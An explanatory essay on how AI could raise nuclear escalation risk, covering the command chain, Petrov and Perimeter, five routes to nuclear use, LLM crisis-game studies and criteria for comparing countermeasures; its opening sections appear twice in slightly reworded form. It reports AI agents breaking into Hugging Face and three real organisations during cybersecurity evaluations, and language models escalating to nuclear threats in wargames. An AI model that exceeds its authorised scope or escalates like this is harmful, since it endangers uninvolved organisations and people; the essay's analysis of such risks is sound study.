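# Reducing nuclear risk from AI: how unilateral, bilateral, multilateral and regulatory measures compare

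## How AI enters nuclear decisions and where the danger lies

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each needs to detect an incoming attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. The people, sensors, computers and communication links that do this make up nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect nuclear decisions from inside NC3, where militaries already use some AI. It can also affect them from outside, because AI in non-nuclear military systems changes what leaders see, how long they have to think and how safe they believe their own weapons are.

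The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted in its 2025 paper *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* that all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Governments can respond to the risk alone, with a rival, in larger groups or through binding rules. Judging these responses requires knowing where AI is used in nuclear decisions and what could go wrong there.

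### From the sensor to the launch

The United States has published far more about its system than Russia or China has, so outsiders can follow only the American chain step by step. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces that chain through an imagined Russian first strike. The whole system is meant to ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order.

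The first step is detection, in which infrared satellites register the heat of missile engines and large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain watch the polar flight paths. American practice calls for indications from independent kinds of sensor, so that a fault in one isn't mistaken for an attack. American air defence was already using large computers to process radar data in the 1950s, and by the 1970s warning satellites were automatically picking missile plumes out of background clutter. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes today's early-warning software as rule-based. The software identifies a launch and its trajectory by fixed rules and passes the result to human operators, who validate it. Nuclear planners have historically preferred such software because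 the same input always gives the same output and an engineer can check why.

Machine learning, in which software derives its own patterns from data, is still experimental in missile warning. The US Missile Defense Agency has tried using it to tell missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings, and Hays lists space debris and solar reflections among the false signals that AI might help filter out. The Pentagon also plans to spread missile warning over many more satellites in different orbits, which raises a certification problem that has little to do with software. Some of the newer sensors haven't gone through the rigorous nuclear certification that the older warning satellites did, and nobody has settled how much weight their data should carry when an officer must decide whether to wake the president.

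The next step is assessment, where officers combine many signals into one judgement about what is happening. AI is already used close to this point. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, has a tool called Pathfinder. Mishra and Reiner report that it fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a common picture. Previously the data was held in separate systems. The fear is that a fused picture can be wrong in a way that no single sensor would reveal, either because the situation is unlike the model's training data or because an adversary has tampered with that data.

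If the warning still seems credible, officials hold a series of conferences over secure lines. The first assesses the data, a missile attack conference confirms the details and coordinates a response, and the last oversees sending the orders. The president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, all take part. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for some submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons.

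For the conference and the presidential decision, planners want decision-support systems, meaning software that sorts data, describes a situation or proposes options to a human who decides. Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that a human will stay in the loop for every action critical to informing and executing a presidential decision. Hays describes possible tools that would model escalation and simulate an opponent's reactions in near real time, but says that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3. Cleaner warning data could leave more time for a longer discussion among more people, though participants under time pressure might treat the machine's recommendation as authoritative.

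Only the president can order a strike. He proves his identity with codes on a card and chooses a prepared option or one that planners have adapted to the crisis. Command centres then send a short encrypted message over several channels at once, including aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message, and no one can act on it alone. Most of the weapons also have electronic locks, which deliberately slow the process and open only with the right code.

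AI's plausible uses at this end of the chain are modest: finding a working channel when an enemy jams the others, spotting faults, and scheduling maintenance. Hays rates maintenance and routine monitoring as low risk. He rates software that reroutes messages as riskier because it could accidentally cut out a key decision-maker. He gives his highest risk rating to an AI-directed strike without human authorisation, which is so far only a fear.

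The public record on Russia and China is much thinner. Russia's best-known case is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that, according to SIPRI, will reportedly operate autonomously when deployed. That autonomy concerns how the weapon travels rather than who decides to release it. China declares that it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, and Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. Hays tells American planners to anticipate increasingly sophisticated AI in both countries' NC3, but this is a planning assumption, not a report of what either has installed.

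### One officer and one machine

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that monitored the country's warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he couldn't prove it. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

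Petrov's courage mattered less than the information he had. He had an idea of how a nuclear war would begin, and he had radar data that disagreed with the satellite warning. Neither came from the system raising the alarm. Had a program merged the satellite and radar data into a single assessment with a confidence score, he might never have seen that they disagreed. Petrov didn't control any missiles. His check worked at the assessment step, by stopping a false warning from going up the chain with his endorsement. This is also only one case, and a different officer on that shift might have reported an attack.

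The standard example of automation at the other end of the chain is also Soviet. Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, entered service in the mid-1980s to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system but settled on one with a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew would fire command rockets if the leadership had given permission in advance, contact with it had been lost and sensors showed nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In flight, the rockets would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

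Perimeter contained no AI in the modern sense, but it shows that a government afraid of losing its leaders went a long way towards automating retaliation, while stopping short of removing the last humans. There was a reasonable argument for the system. Leaders who are confident that retaliation will happen without them have less reason to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Perimeter could therefore reduce the pressure on a Soviet leader to fire quickly, but it could also create a new way for things to go wrong.

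### Five routes to nuclear use

Analysts usually distinguish between deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Escalation is inadvertent when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental when it follows from a mistake or an unauthorised act. AI can contribute to all three. Sorting the dangers by mechanism is more useful for comparing countermeasures, and five mechanisms cover most of the concerns in the literature.

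1. False or misleading warning. Sensors or software report an attack that isn't happening, or present a conventional strike as a nuclear one. This happened before AI: in 1979 a training tape produced a false warning of a Soviet missile attack at NORAD. AI could lower this risk by filtering out false signals, or raise it through models that fail on unfamiliar inputs and through data that an adversary has poisoned. How much a false warning matters depends on what the state would do next. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first detonations, or ride out the attack before responding.

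2. Less time to decide, and automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It belongs with time pressure because hurried people check less. SIPRI warns that opaque recommendations can tilt a decision-maker towards acting, and that operators who lean on software lose the skill to do without it. Hays points to the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case of what happens when acceleration squeezes out deliberation. The software needn't be wrong for this route to open. It is enough that everyone comes to expect an answer in seconds.

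3. AI-aided tracking and targeting that threatens second-strike capability. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, and it usually protects that ability by hiding submarines at sea and moving missile launchers around on land. Software that combines many sensors might help a rival find them, and so make counterforce, an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces or their command system, look feasible. A government that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them early. That undermines strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. Fear is sufficient here. The tracking doesn't have to work, and the AI doesn't have to be anywhere near NC3.

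4. AI-enabled cyber intrusion into NC3, whether ordered or accidental. SIPRI gives the example of a sophisticated attack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces: the attacker may want to disrupt a conventional campaign, and the target responds as if its deterrent were under attack. Such mixed systems exist. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites have nuclear certification, yet Hays notes that in practice they have mostly carried conventional traffic. As for accidents, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the testing group METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The same month Anthropic disclosed that its models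 had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. NC3 networks ought to be far harder targets than a company's servers, but a state that traced an intrusion to a rival's laboratory would still have to guess whether anybody had meant it.

5. Hasty adoption driven by competition. A military installs a system before it understands it, because it believes a rival is about to do the same. Mishra and Reiner observe that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 didn't mention AI directly, while by 2025 Strategic Command was asking for data scientists and looking for ways to bring AI into the nuclear architecture. A change of language proves little about haste. Better evidence comes from Hays, who reports that satellite networks which may feed into NC3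 are going up faster than anyone is answering the legal and technical questions about certifying them. This route works mainly by making the others worse.

The routes overlap in a crisis. A false warning is most dangerous when there is little time to question it, and a state that already fears for its submarines will assume the worst about an intrusion into its satellites. The routes still need different remedies. A second person at the console helps with the first route and may help with the second, but does very little to reassure a government that thinks its rival can find its submarines.

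### What language models do in simulated crises

The evidence that has drawn the most attention concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three of them, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another in a nuclear crisis game at King's College London. They played 21 games over 329 turns. Each model played the leader of a fictional nuclear power loosely based on the United States or the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action from a 30-step ladder running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention.

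The widely repeated figure is that 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of the 21, saw tactical nuclear use. Payne gives each rung a number, which the models didn't see, and counts any action scoring 450 or more as tactical use. Strategic nuclear threats score 850 and a "final nuclear warning" scores 950, so a model that jumped straight to a threat would seem to count as well, even if it never fired anything. A game also counts towards the 95 per cent if either side crosses the threshold just once, and an average game contained about thirty separate choices.

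All-out strategic war occurred only three times. In two of those cases, the model had chosen a lower action and the game's accident rule raised it to the maximum. The rule gave nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 per cent chance of landing one to three rungs higher than intended, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

Some of the less quoted results are more worrying. The ladder offered eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line in 17 per cent of its open-ended games, but in every game with a deadline. This is a good reason to worry about route 2, because a system can look restrained in ordinary testing and then lose that restraint as a deadline approaches.

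Does this tell us what governments would do? I don't think anyone should read it that way, and Payne doesn't claim it.

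## How AI enters nuclear decisions and where the danger lies

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each needs to detect an incoming attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. The people, sensors, computers and links that do this make up nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect nuclear decisions from inside NC3, where militaries already use some AI. It can also affect them from outside, because AI in conventional military systems changes what leaders see, how long they have to think and how safe they believe their own weapons are.

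The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted in its 2025 paper *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* that all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Governments can respond to the risk alone, with a rival, in larger groups or through binding rules. Judging any of these responses requires knowing where AI is used in nuclear decisions and what could go wrong there.

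### From the sensor to the launch

The United States has published far more about its system than Russia or China has, so outsiders can follow only the American chain step by step. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces that chain through an imagined Russian first strike. The whole system is designed so that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order.

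The first step is to detect incoming missiles. Infrared satellites register the heat of missile engines, and large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain watch the polar flight paths. American practice calls for indications from independent kinds of sensor, so that a fault in one isn't mistaken for an attack. Automation at this step is decades old. American air defence used large computers to process radar data in the 1950s, and by the 1970s warning satellites were automatically picking out missile plumes from background clutter. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes today's early-warning software as using fixed rules to identify a launch and its trajectory. Human operators then validate the result. Nuclear planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning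 they can predict and verify.

Machine learning, in which software derives its own patterns from data, is experimental in missile warning. The US Missile Defense Agency has tried such algorithms for telling missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings, and Hays lists space debris and solar reflections among the false signals that AI might help filter out. The Pentagon is also spreading missile warning over many more satellites in different orbits, which raises a certification problem that has little to do with software. The older warning satellites went through rigorous nuclear certification, but some of the newer sensors haven't, and nobody has settled how much weight their data should carry when an officer must decide whether to wake the president.

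The next step is assessment, where officers combine many signals into one judgement about what is happening. AI is already used close to this step. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, has a tool called Pathfinder. Mishra and Reiner report that it fuses data from more than 300 sensors into a common picture. The data used to sit in separate systems. The fear is that a fused picture can be wrong in a way that no single sensor would reveal, either because the situation is unlike the model's training data or because an adversary has tampered with that data.

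If the warning holds up, officials hold a series of conferences over secure lines. The first assesses the data, a missile attack conference confirms the details and coordinates a response, and the last oversees the sending of orders. The president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, all take part. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons.

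Planners want to use decision-support systems in the conference and the presidential decision. This software sorts data, describes a situation or proposes options to a human who decides. Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that a human will stay in the loop for every action critical to informing and executing a presidential decision. Hays describes possible tools that would model escalation and simulate an opponent's reactions in near real time, but says that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3. Some hope that cleaner warning data would leave time for a longer discussion among more people, but others fear that participants would treat the machine's recommendation as authoritative because they have so little time.

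Only the president can order a nuclear strike. He proves his identity with codes on a card and picks from prepared strike options or ones that planners have adapted to the crisis. Command centres then send a short encrypted message over several channels at once, including aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message, and no one can act on it alone. Most of the weapons also have electronic locks that deliberately slow the process and open only with an authorised command.

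AI's plausible uses at this end of the chain are mostly modest, such as finding a working channel when an enemy jams the others, spotting faults and scheduling maintenance. Hays rates maintenance and routine monitoring as low risk, but rates software that reroutes messages higher because it could unintentionally cut a key decision-maker out of the conversation. He puts an AI-directed strike without human authorisation, which is still hypothetical, in his highest risk category.

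The public record on Russia and China is much thinner. Russia's best-known case is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that, according to SIPRI, will reportedly operate autonomously once in service. That autonomy concerns how the weapon travels rather than who decides to release it. China declares that it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, and Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. Hays tells American planners to anticipate increasingly sophisticated AI in both countries' NC3, but this is a planning assumption, not evidence of what either country has installed.

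### Petrov and Perimeter

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that monitored the country's new warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he couldn't prove it. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also didn't fully trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

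Petrov could check the alarm against his own idea of how a nuclear war would begin and against radar data that disagreed with the satellite warning. Neither came from the system raising the alarm, and both matter more than his courage, which people often and fairly emphasize. Had a program merged the satellite and radar data into a single assessment with a confidence score, he might never have seen the disagreement. Petrov didn't control any missiles, and his check worked at the assessment step, where he kept a false warning from going up the chain with his endorsement. This is only one case, and a different officer on that shift might have reported an attack.

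The standard example of automation at the launch end of the chain is also Soviet. Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, entered service in the mid-1980s to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system but settled on one with a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew would fire command rockets if the leadership had given permission in advance, contact with it had been lost and sensors showed nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In flight, the rockets would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

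Perimeter contained no AI in the modern sense, but it shows that a government afraid of losing its leaders automated much of its retaliation while keeping some humans involved. There was also a reasonable argument for the system, since leaders who are confident that retaliation will happen without them have less reason to launch on warning, that is, to fire after sensors report an attack but before the incoming warheads land. Perimeter could therefore ease the pressure on a general secretary with minutes to decide, but it could also create a new way for things to go wrong.

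### Five routes to nuclear use

Analysts usually divide escalation into deliberate, inadvertent (a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to) and accidental (the result of a mistake or an unauthorised act). AI can contribute to all three, but sorting the dangers by mechanism is more useful for comparing countermeasures. Five mechanisms cover most of the concerns.

1. False or misleading warning. Sensors or software report an attack that isn't happening, or present a conventional strike as a nuclear one. This happened before modern AI: in 1979 a training tape produced a false warning of a Soviet missile attack at NORAD. AI could lower this risk by filtering out false signals, or raise it through models that fail on unfamiliar inputs and through data that an adversary has poisoned. How much a false warning matters depends on what the state would do next. The United States deliberately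 leaves unclear whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first detonations, or ride out the attack before responding.

2. Less time to decide, and automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It belongs with time pressure because hurried people check less. SIPRI warns that opaque recommendations can tilt a decision-maker towards acting, and lists the loss of operators' own skills among the hazards. Hays points to the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case of what happens when speed squeezes out corroboration and deliberation. The software needn't be wrong for this route to open. It is enough that everyone comes to expect an answer in seconds.

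3. AI-aided tracking and targeting that threatens second-strike capability. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike, and it usually protects that ability by hiding submarines at sea and moving missile launchers around on land. Software that combines many sensors might help a rival find them, and so make counterforce, an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces or their command system, look feasible. A government that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them early. That undermines strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. Fear is sufficient here. The tracking doesn't have to work, and the AI doesn't have to be anywhere near NC3.

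4. AI-enabled cyber intrusion into NC3, whether ordered or accidental. SIPRI gives the example of a sophisticated attack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces: the target may respond as if its deterrent were under attack, whatever the attacker had in mind. Such mixed systems exist. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites have nuclear certification, yet Hays notes that in practice they have mostly carried conventional traffic. As for accidents, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the testing group METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The same month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three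 real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. NC3 networks ought to be far harder targets than a company's servers, but a state that traced an intrusion to a rival's laboratory would still have to guess whether anybody had meant it.

5. Hasty adoption driven by competition. A military installs a system before it understands it, because it believes a rival is about to do the same. Mishra and Reiner observe that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 didn't mention AI directly, while by 2025 Strategic Command was asking for data scientists and looking for ways to bring AI into the nuclear architecture. A change of language proves little about haste. Better evidence comes from Hays, who reports that satellite networks which may feed into NC3 are going up faster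 than anyone is answering the legal and technical questions about certifying them. This route works mainly by making the others worse.

The routes overlap in a real crisis. A false warning is most dangerous when there is little time to question it, and a state that already fears for its submarines will assume the worst about an intrusion into its satellites. The routes still need different remedies. A second human at the console helps with the first route and may help with the second, but does very little to reassure a government that thinks its rival can find its submarines.

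### What language models do in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, against one another in a nuclear crisis game at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns. Each played the leader of a fictional nuclear power, with profiles that drew on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions came from a 30-step ladder running from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

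Payne's headline figure is that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of 21. Payne gives each rung of the escalation ladder a score, which the models didn't see, and counts any action scoring 450 or more as tactical use. But strategic nuclear threats score 850 and a "final nuclear warning" scores 950, so a model that jumped straight to a threat would seem to count as well, even if it never fired a weapon. A game also counts if either side crosses the threshold just once, and an average game contained about thirty separate choices.

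All-out strategic war was rare, occurring only three times. In two of those cases, the model had chosen a lower action and the game's accident rule raised it to the maximum. Under that rule, nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of landing one to three rungs higher than the player had chosen, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

Other results are arguably more worrying. No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Time pressure also seems to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 line in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. Even so, the possibility that a model that looks restrained may escalate under a deadline is a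 good reason to take route 2 seriously.

None of this shows what governments would do, and Payne stresses how artificial the scenarios are. The rules reward escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead wins the game. One of the two leaders had a profile of high risk tolerance, and some scenarios presented the opportunity as one that might not come again. A real president has advisers who object and a country that would suffer the retaliation. Payne also concedes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding and that newer versions would soon replace the models.

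A larger test with a different design produced less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the acting state and the wording and asking each version five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and even the model that chose nuclear use most often did so in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

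The two sets of numbers are compatible because one counts whole games played over many turns and the other counts single answers from a fixed menu. The 95 per cent figure is not the rate at which AI "chooses" nuclear war. The more awkward result in the larger test is that all five runs of the same question agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. An officer who asked such a system the same question twice could easily get two different recommendations, but under time pressure he would probably ask only once and not see the inconsistency.

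### Would any government hand over the launch decision?

There is a strong case that the main danger from AI in nuclear decisions is human misjudgement, rather than a computer firing the missiles. A president could be free to decide and still decide badly, relying on an assessment that software helped to produce. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne writes that no one proposes giving such decisions to language models. Leaders also have little to gain from giving up their most consequential power.

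The five routes mostly support this, since none of them requires a machine with launch authority. Delegation still can't be dismissed altogether, because the fear behind Perimeter, that a first strike would kill the leadership, hasn't gone away. Payne also cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz indicating that nuclear threats that rest on automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. A weak or frightened government could find that added credibility attractive.

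The line between deciding and delegating is also less clear than official statements suggest. Hays argues that nominal human oversight often collapses under time pressure, complexity and automation bias. A leader might have six minutes, one assessment and one recommended option. He would still give the order, and his government could truthfully say that a human was in control. Whether this counts as human control depends on what human control requires, which is disputed, and on whether he had independent evidence to check the assessment against, as Petrov did when the radars detected nothing.

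## How to compare measures: relevance, efficiency and feasibility

Several measures could help a leader who has six minutes to decide and only one assessment to rely on. The leader's military could build a second warning system that shares no software with the first. The government could agree with a rival that neither will interfere with the other's command networks, or it could press for a treaty that bans AI from certain nuclear functions. These measures would reduce risk by different amounts, and some need the consent of other governments, which may never give it.

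SIPRI developed a scheme for choosing among such measures during a two-year project that included workshops in Stockholm, Beijing, Colombo, New York, Geneva and Seoul. In the final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) asked which risks to reduce, how to reduce them and where states should discuss the measures.

### What, how and where

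Boulanin and colleagues sort the risks into three levels. The broadest covers faults in the technology itself, whoever uses it: machine-learning systems behave unpredictably, autonomous systems are unreliable, and attackers can fool both. The middle level covers military uses in general, with dangers such as faster fighting, misread intentions and weaker human control. The narrowest level, nuclear weapons, largely overlaps with the five routes but adds forged video or audio aimed at nuclear decision-makers. Different people can act at each level. Governments meeting to discuss nuclear weapons can't make machine learning predictable by themselves, because universities and companies have much of the relevant knowledge. Progress on the general problem still helps with the nuclear one, since a reliable way to test machine-learning software would be as useful in missile warning as anywhere else.

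The "how" question is whether states should act alone, agree on confidence-building measures or regulate internationally. Confidence-building measures, such as notifications and hotlines, make intentions clearer without limiting weapons. A state acting alone can move quickly, but its rivals may not follow and it can easily reverse course. International law carries the most authority, but negotiations can take decades and produce only the weak terms that every party will accept. Boulanin and colleagues regard confidence-building measures as a useful compromise because they are easier to agree on than a treaty and can still include verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another keeps its promise.

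The "where" question is which forum has the right members and enough technical knowledge. The diplomats who review the Non-Proliferation Treaty may lack the expertise, and the Conference on Disarmament works by consensus and had achieved nothing substantial in two decades. The remaining UN option is the First Committee of the General Assembly, which can set up groups of governmental experts.

Boulanin and colleagues also divide measures into technical, organisational and policy ones. Roughly, a technical measure changes the machine, an organisational measure changes what people do around it, and a policy measure changes what a government declares or agrees to. Technical and organisational measures often come in pairs. For example, a rule that no launch decision should rest on a single source of information can be supported technically by using different types of sensor and several algorithms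 that do the same job but were trained on different data sets, and organisationally by having trained analysts who can tell when the output may be wrong. Training matters because a human who makes the final decision can still make a serious mistake, as happened when American Patriot air-defence batteries hit friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Policy measures range from publishing a military AI doctrine to lowering the alert level of nuclear forces and negotiating arms control.

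The European Leadership Network's *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (2024) instead offers a framework with which each nuclear-armed state can assess how new technologies affect its own NC3 and look for remedies. Comparing a domestic remedy with a treaty is a separate task, and the SIPRI scheme needs to be somewhat more precise before it can be used for that.

The main gap is that Boulanin and colleagues don't define their criteria. They say that the choice of measure depends on "relevance, efficiency and, most importantly, feasibility". Elsewhere they ask whether a measure is "adequate, implementable and effective", as if this were the same test, although an effective measure can be very inefficient.

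They also use "regulatory" in an unusual way, to cover only international frameworks, including non-binding soft law such as political declarations and codes of conduct. This definition excludes a domestic statute against automating nuclear launch. The term is clearer if it covers only binding rules, domestic or international, and political commitments are called pledges. The three levels of risk help to show who might fix a problem, but they don't trace how the problem leads to nuclear use, as the five routes do.

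### Four criteria

A measure is relevant if it acts on a route to nuclear use that accounts for a meaningful share of the risk. Experts disagree about those shares. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction). Respondents estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and how various events would change that estimate. The median forecast stayed the same when respondents considered ballistic missile submarines becoming easier to detect, which is the reason AI-aided tracking looks dangerous. If the respondents are right, protecting submarines from detection is less relevant than theories of strategic stability suggest.

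Effectiveness is how much risk a measure removes once states have adopted it and comply with it. A relevant measure can still be ineffective. For example, pledges of human control concern the most important decision in the chain, but *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some experts see "little more than an illusion of safety" in such pledges without benchmarks.

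A measure's efficiency is its effectiveness relative to the money, time, secrecy and military capability a state must give up for it. Two measures that prevent the same number of false alarms can therefore differ greatly in efficiency. Secrecy can be the greatest sacrifice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) describes a crisis exercise whose participants debated whether to share methods of testing AI with adversaries. Better testing on all sides would make accidents less likely, but a state that shared too much would help its adversary build better weapons.

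Feasibility is the likelihood that the states whose consent a measure needs will adopt it and keep to it. It is better to estimate adoption and compliance separately, because states may easily break a promise that was easy to make.

Summits show that a measure can be feasible but irrelevant. Rival leaders manage to hold them even in bad times, but in the survey by Williams and colleagues, a summit between adversaries also left the median forecast unchanged. Respondents thought a secure crisis communications network linking all the nuclear-armed states would lower the risk considerably, so a summit that produced one would be relevant.

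A universal promise not to use nuclear weapons first is relevant, because it bears on the decision to strike first, but for now it is infeasible. Boulanin and colleagues call it one of the most effective ways to prevent the kinds of escalation they describe. They also think it highly unlikely that Russia, the United States, France or Britain would seriously consider it, and they note that the views of American allies in Europe and East Asia discourage the United States from adopting it. Some Russian and American participants in the workshops didn't agree that it would be desirable.

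An international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems is harder to place. Su and colleagues suggest it as an example of an easily achievable goal, partly because no such system is thought to be in operation. For the same reason, a ban would remove little risk today. The case for it is that states give up a weapon more readily before they depend on it. It is doubtful, though, that a ban would be easy to achieve, because Russia is developing Poseidon and may think it would have to give something up.

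### Who acts and how firmly they commit

Unilateral, bilateral and multilateral describe how many states act, while regulatory describes the kind of commitment they make. The Institute for Security and Technology comes close to this distinction by setting out each measure on a scale. For instance, a rule that a human must stay in the loop can start as an official's public statement, become a national declaration or a bilateral commitment, and end up as a multilateral agreement, with little change in its content.

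A commitment does not necessarily become firmer as more states join it, although it can look that way because the Institute puts effort and international collaboration on the same line. Even a declaration signed by fifty states may not bind any of them. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban the use of government money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. Such a law would be both unilateral and regulatory, because one state would act without asking any rival and the rule would bind its own officials.

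| Who acts | Political pledge | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| One state | An official's statement that a human will stay in the loop | A domestic law against funding autonomous nuclear launch |
| Two states | The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 on human control | The Soviet-American agreement of 1972 on incidents at sea |
| Many states | The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 |

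The two agreements from 1972 have nothing to do with AI, but they show what form a binding rule can take. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, so a rule can be binding even if nobody can check compliance.

Feasibility depends partly on how many states must consent and how binding the commitment is. Each additional state whose consent is required is another that can refuse. A binding commitment may deter some states from signing, but it is harder to abandon afterwards.

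### A worked comparison

The numbers in the following example are invented. They concern the risk that military AI contributes to nuclear war, rather than the risk of nuclear war from all causes. One measure is a safety review in which a single state examines the AI in its own nuclear systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a standard framework for such assessments in the United States. The other measure is a treaty among the nuclear-armed states. For each, the expected reduction in risk is

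share of the risk it acts on × cut in that share × chance of adoption × chance of being kept.

| Invented figures | One-state safety review | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk it acts on | 30% | 60% |
| Cut in that share | 50% | 70% |
| Effectiveness (share × cut) | 15% | 42% |
| Chance of adoption | 80% | 5% |
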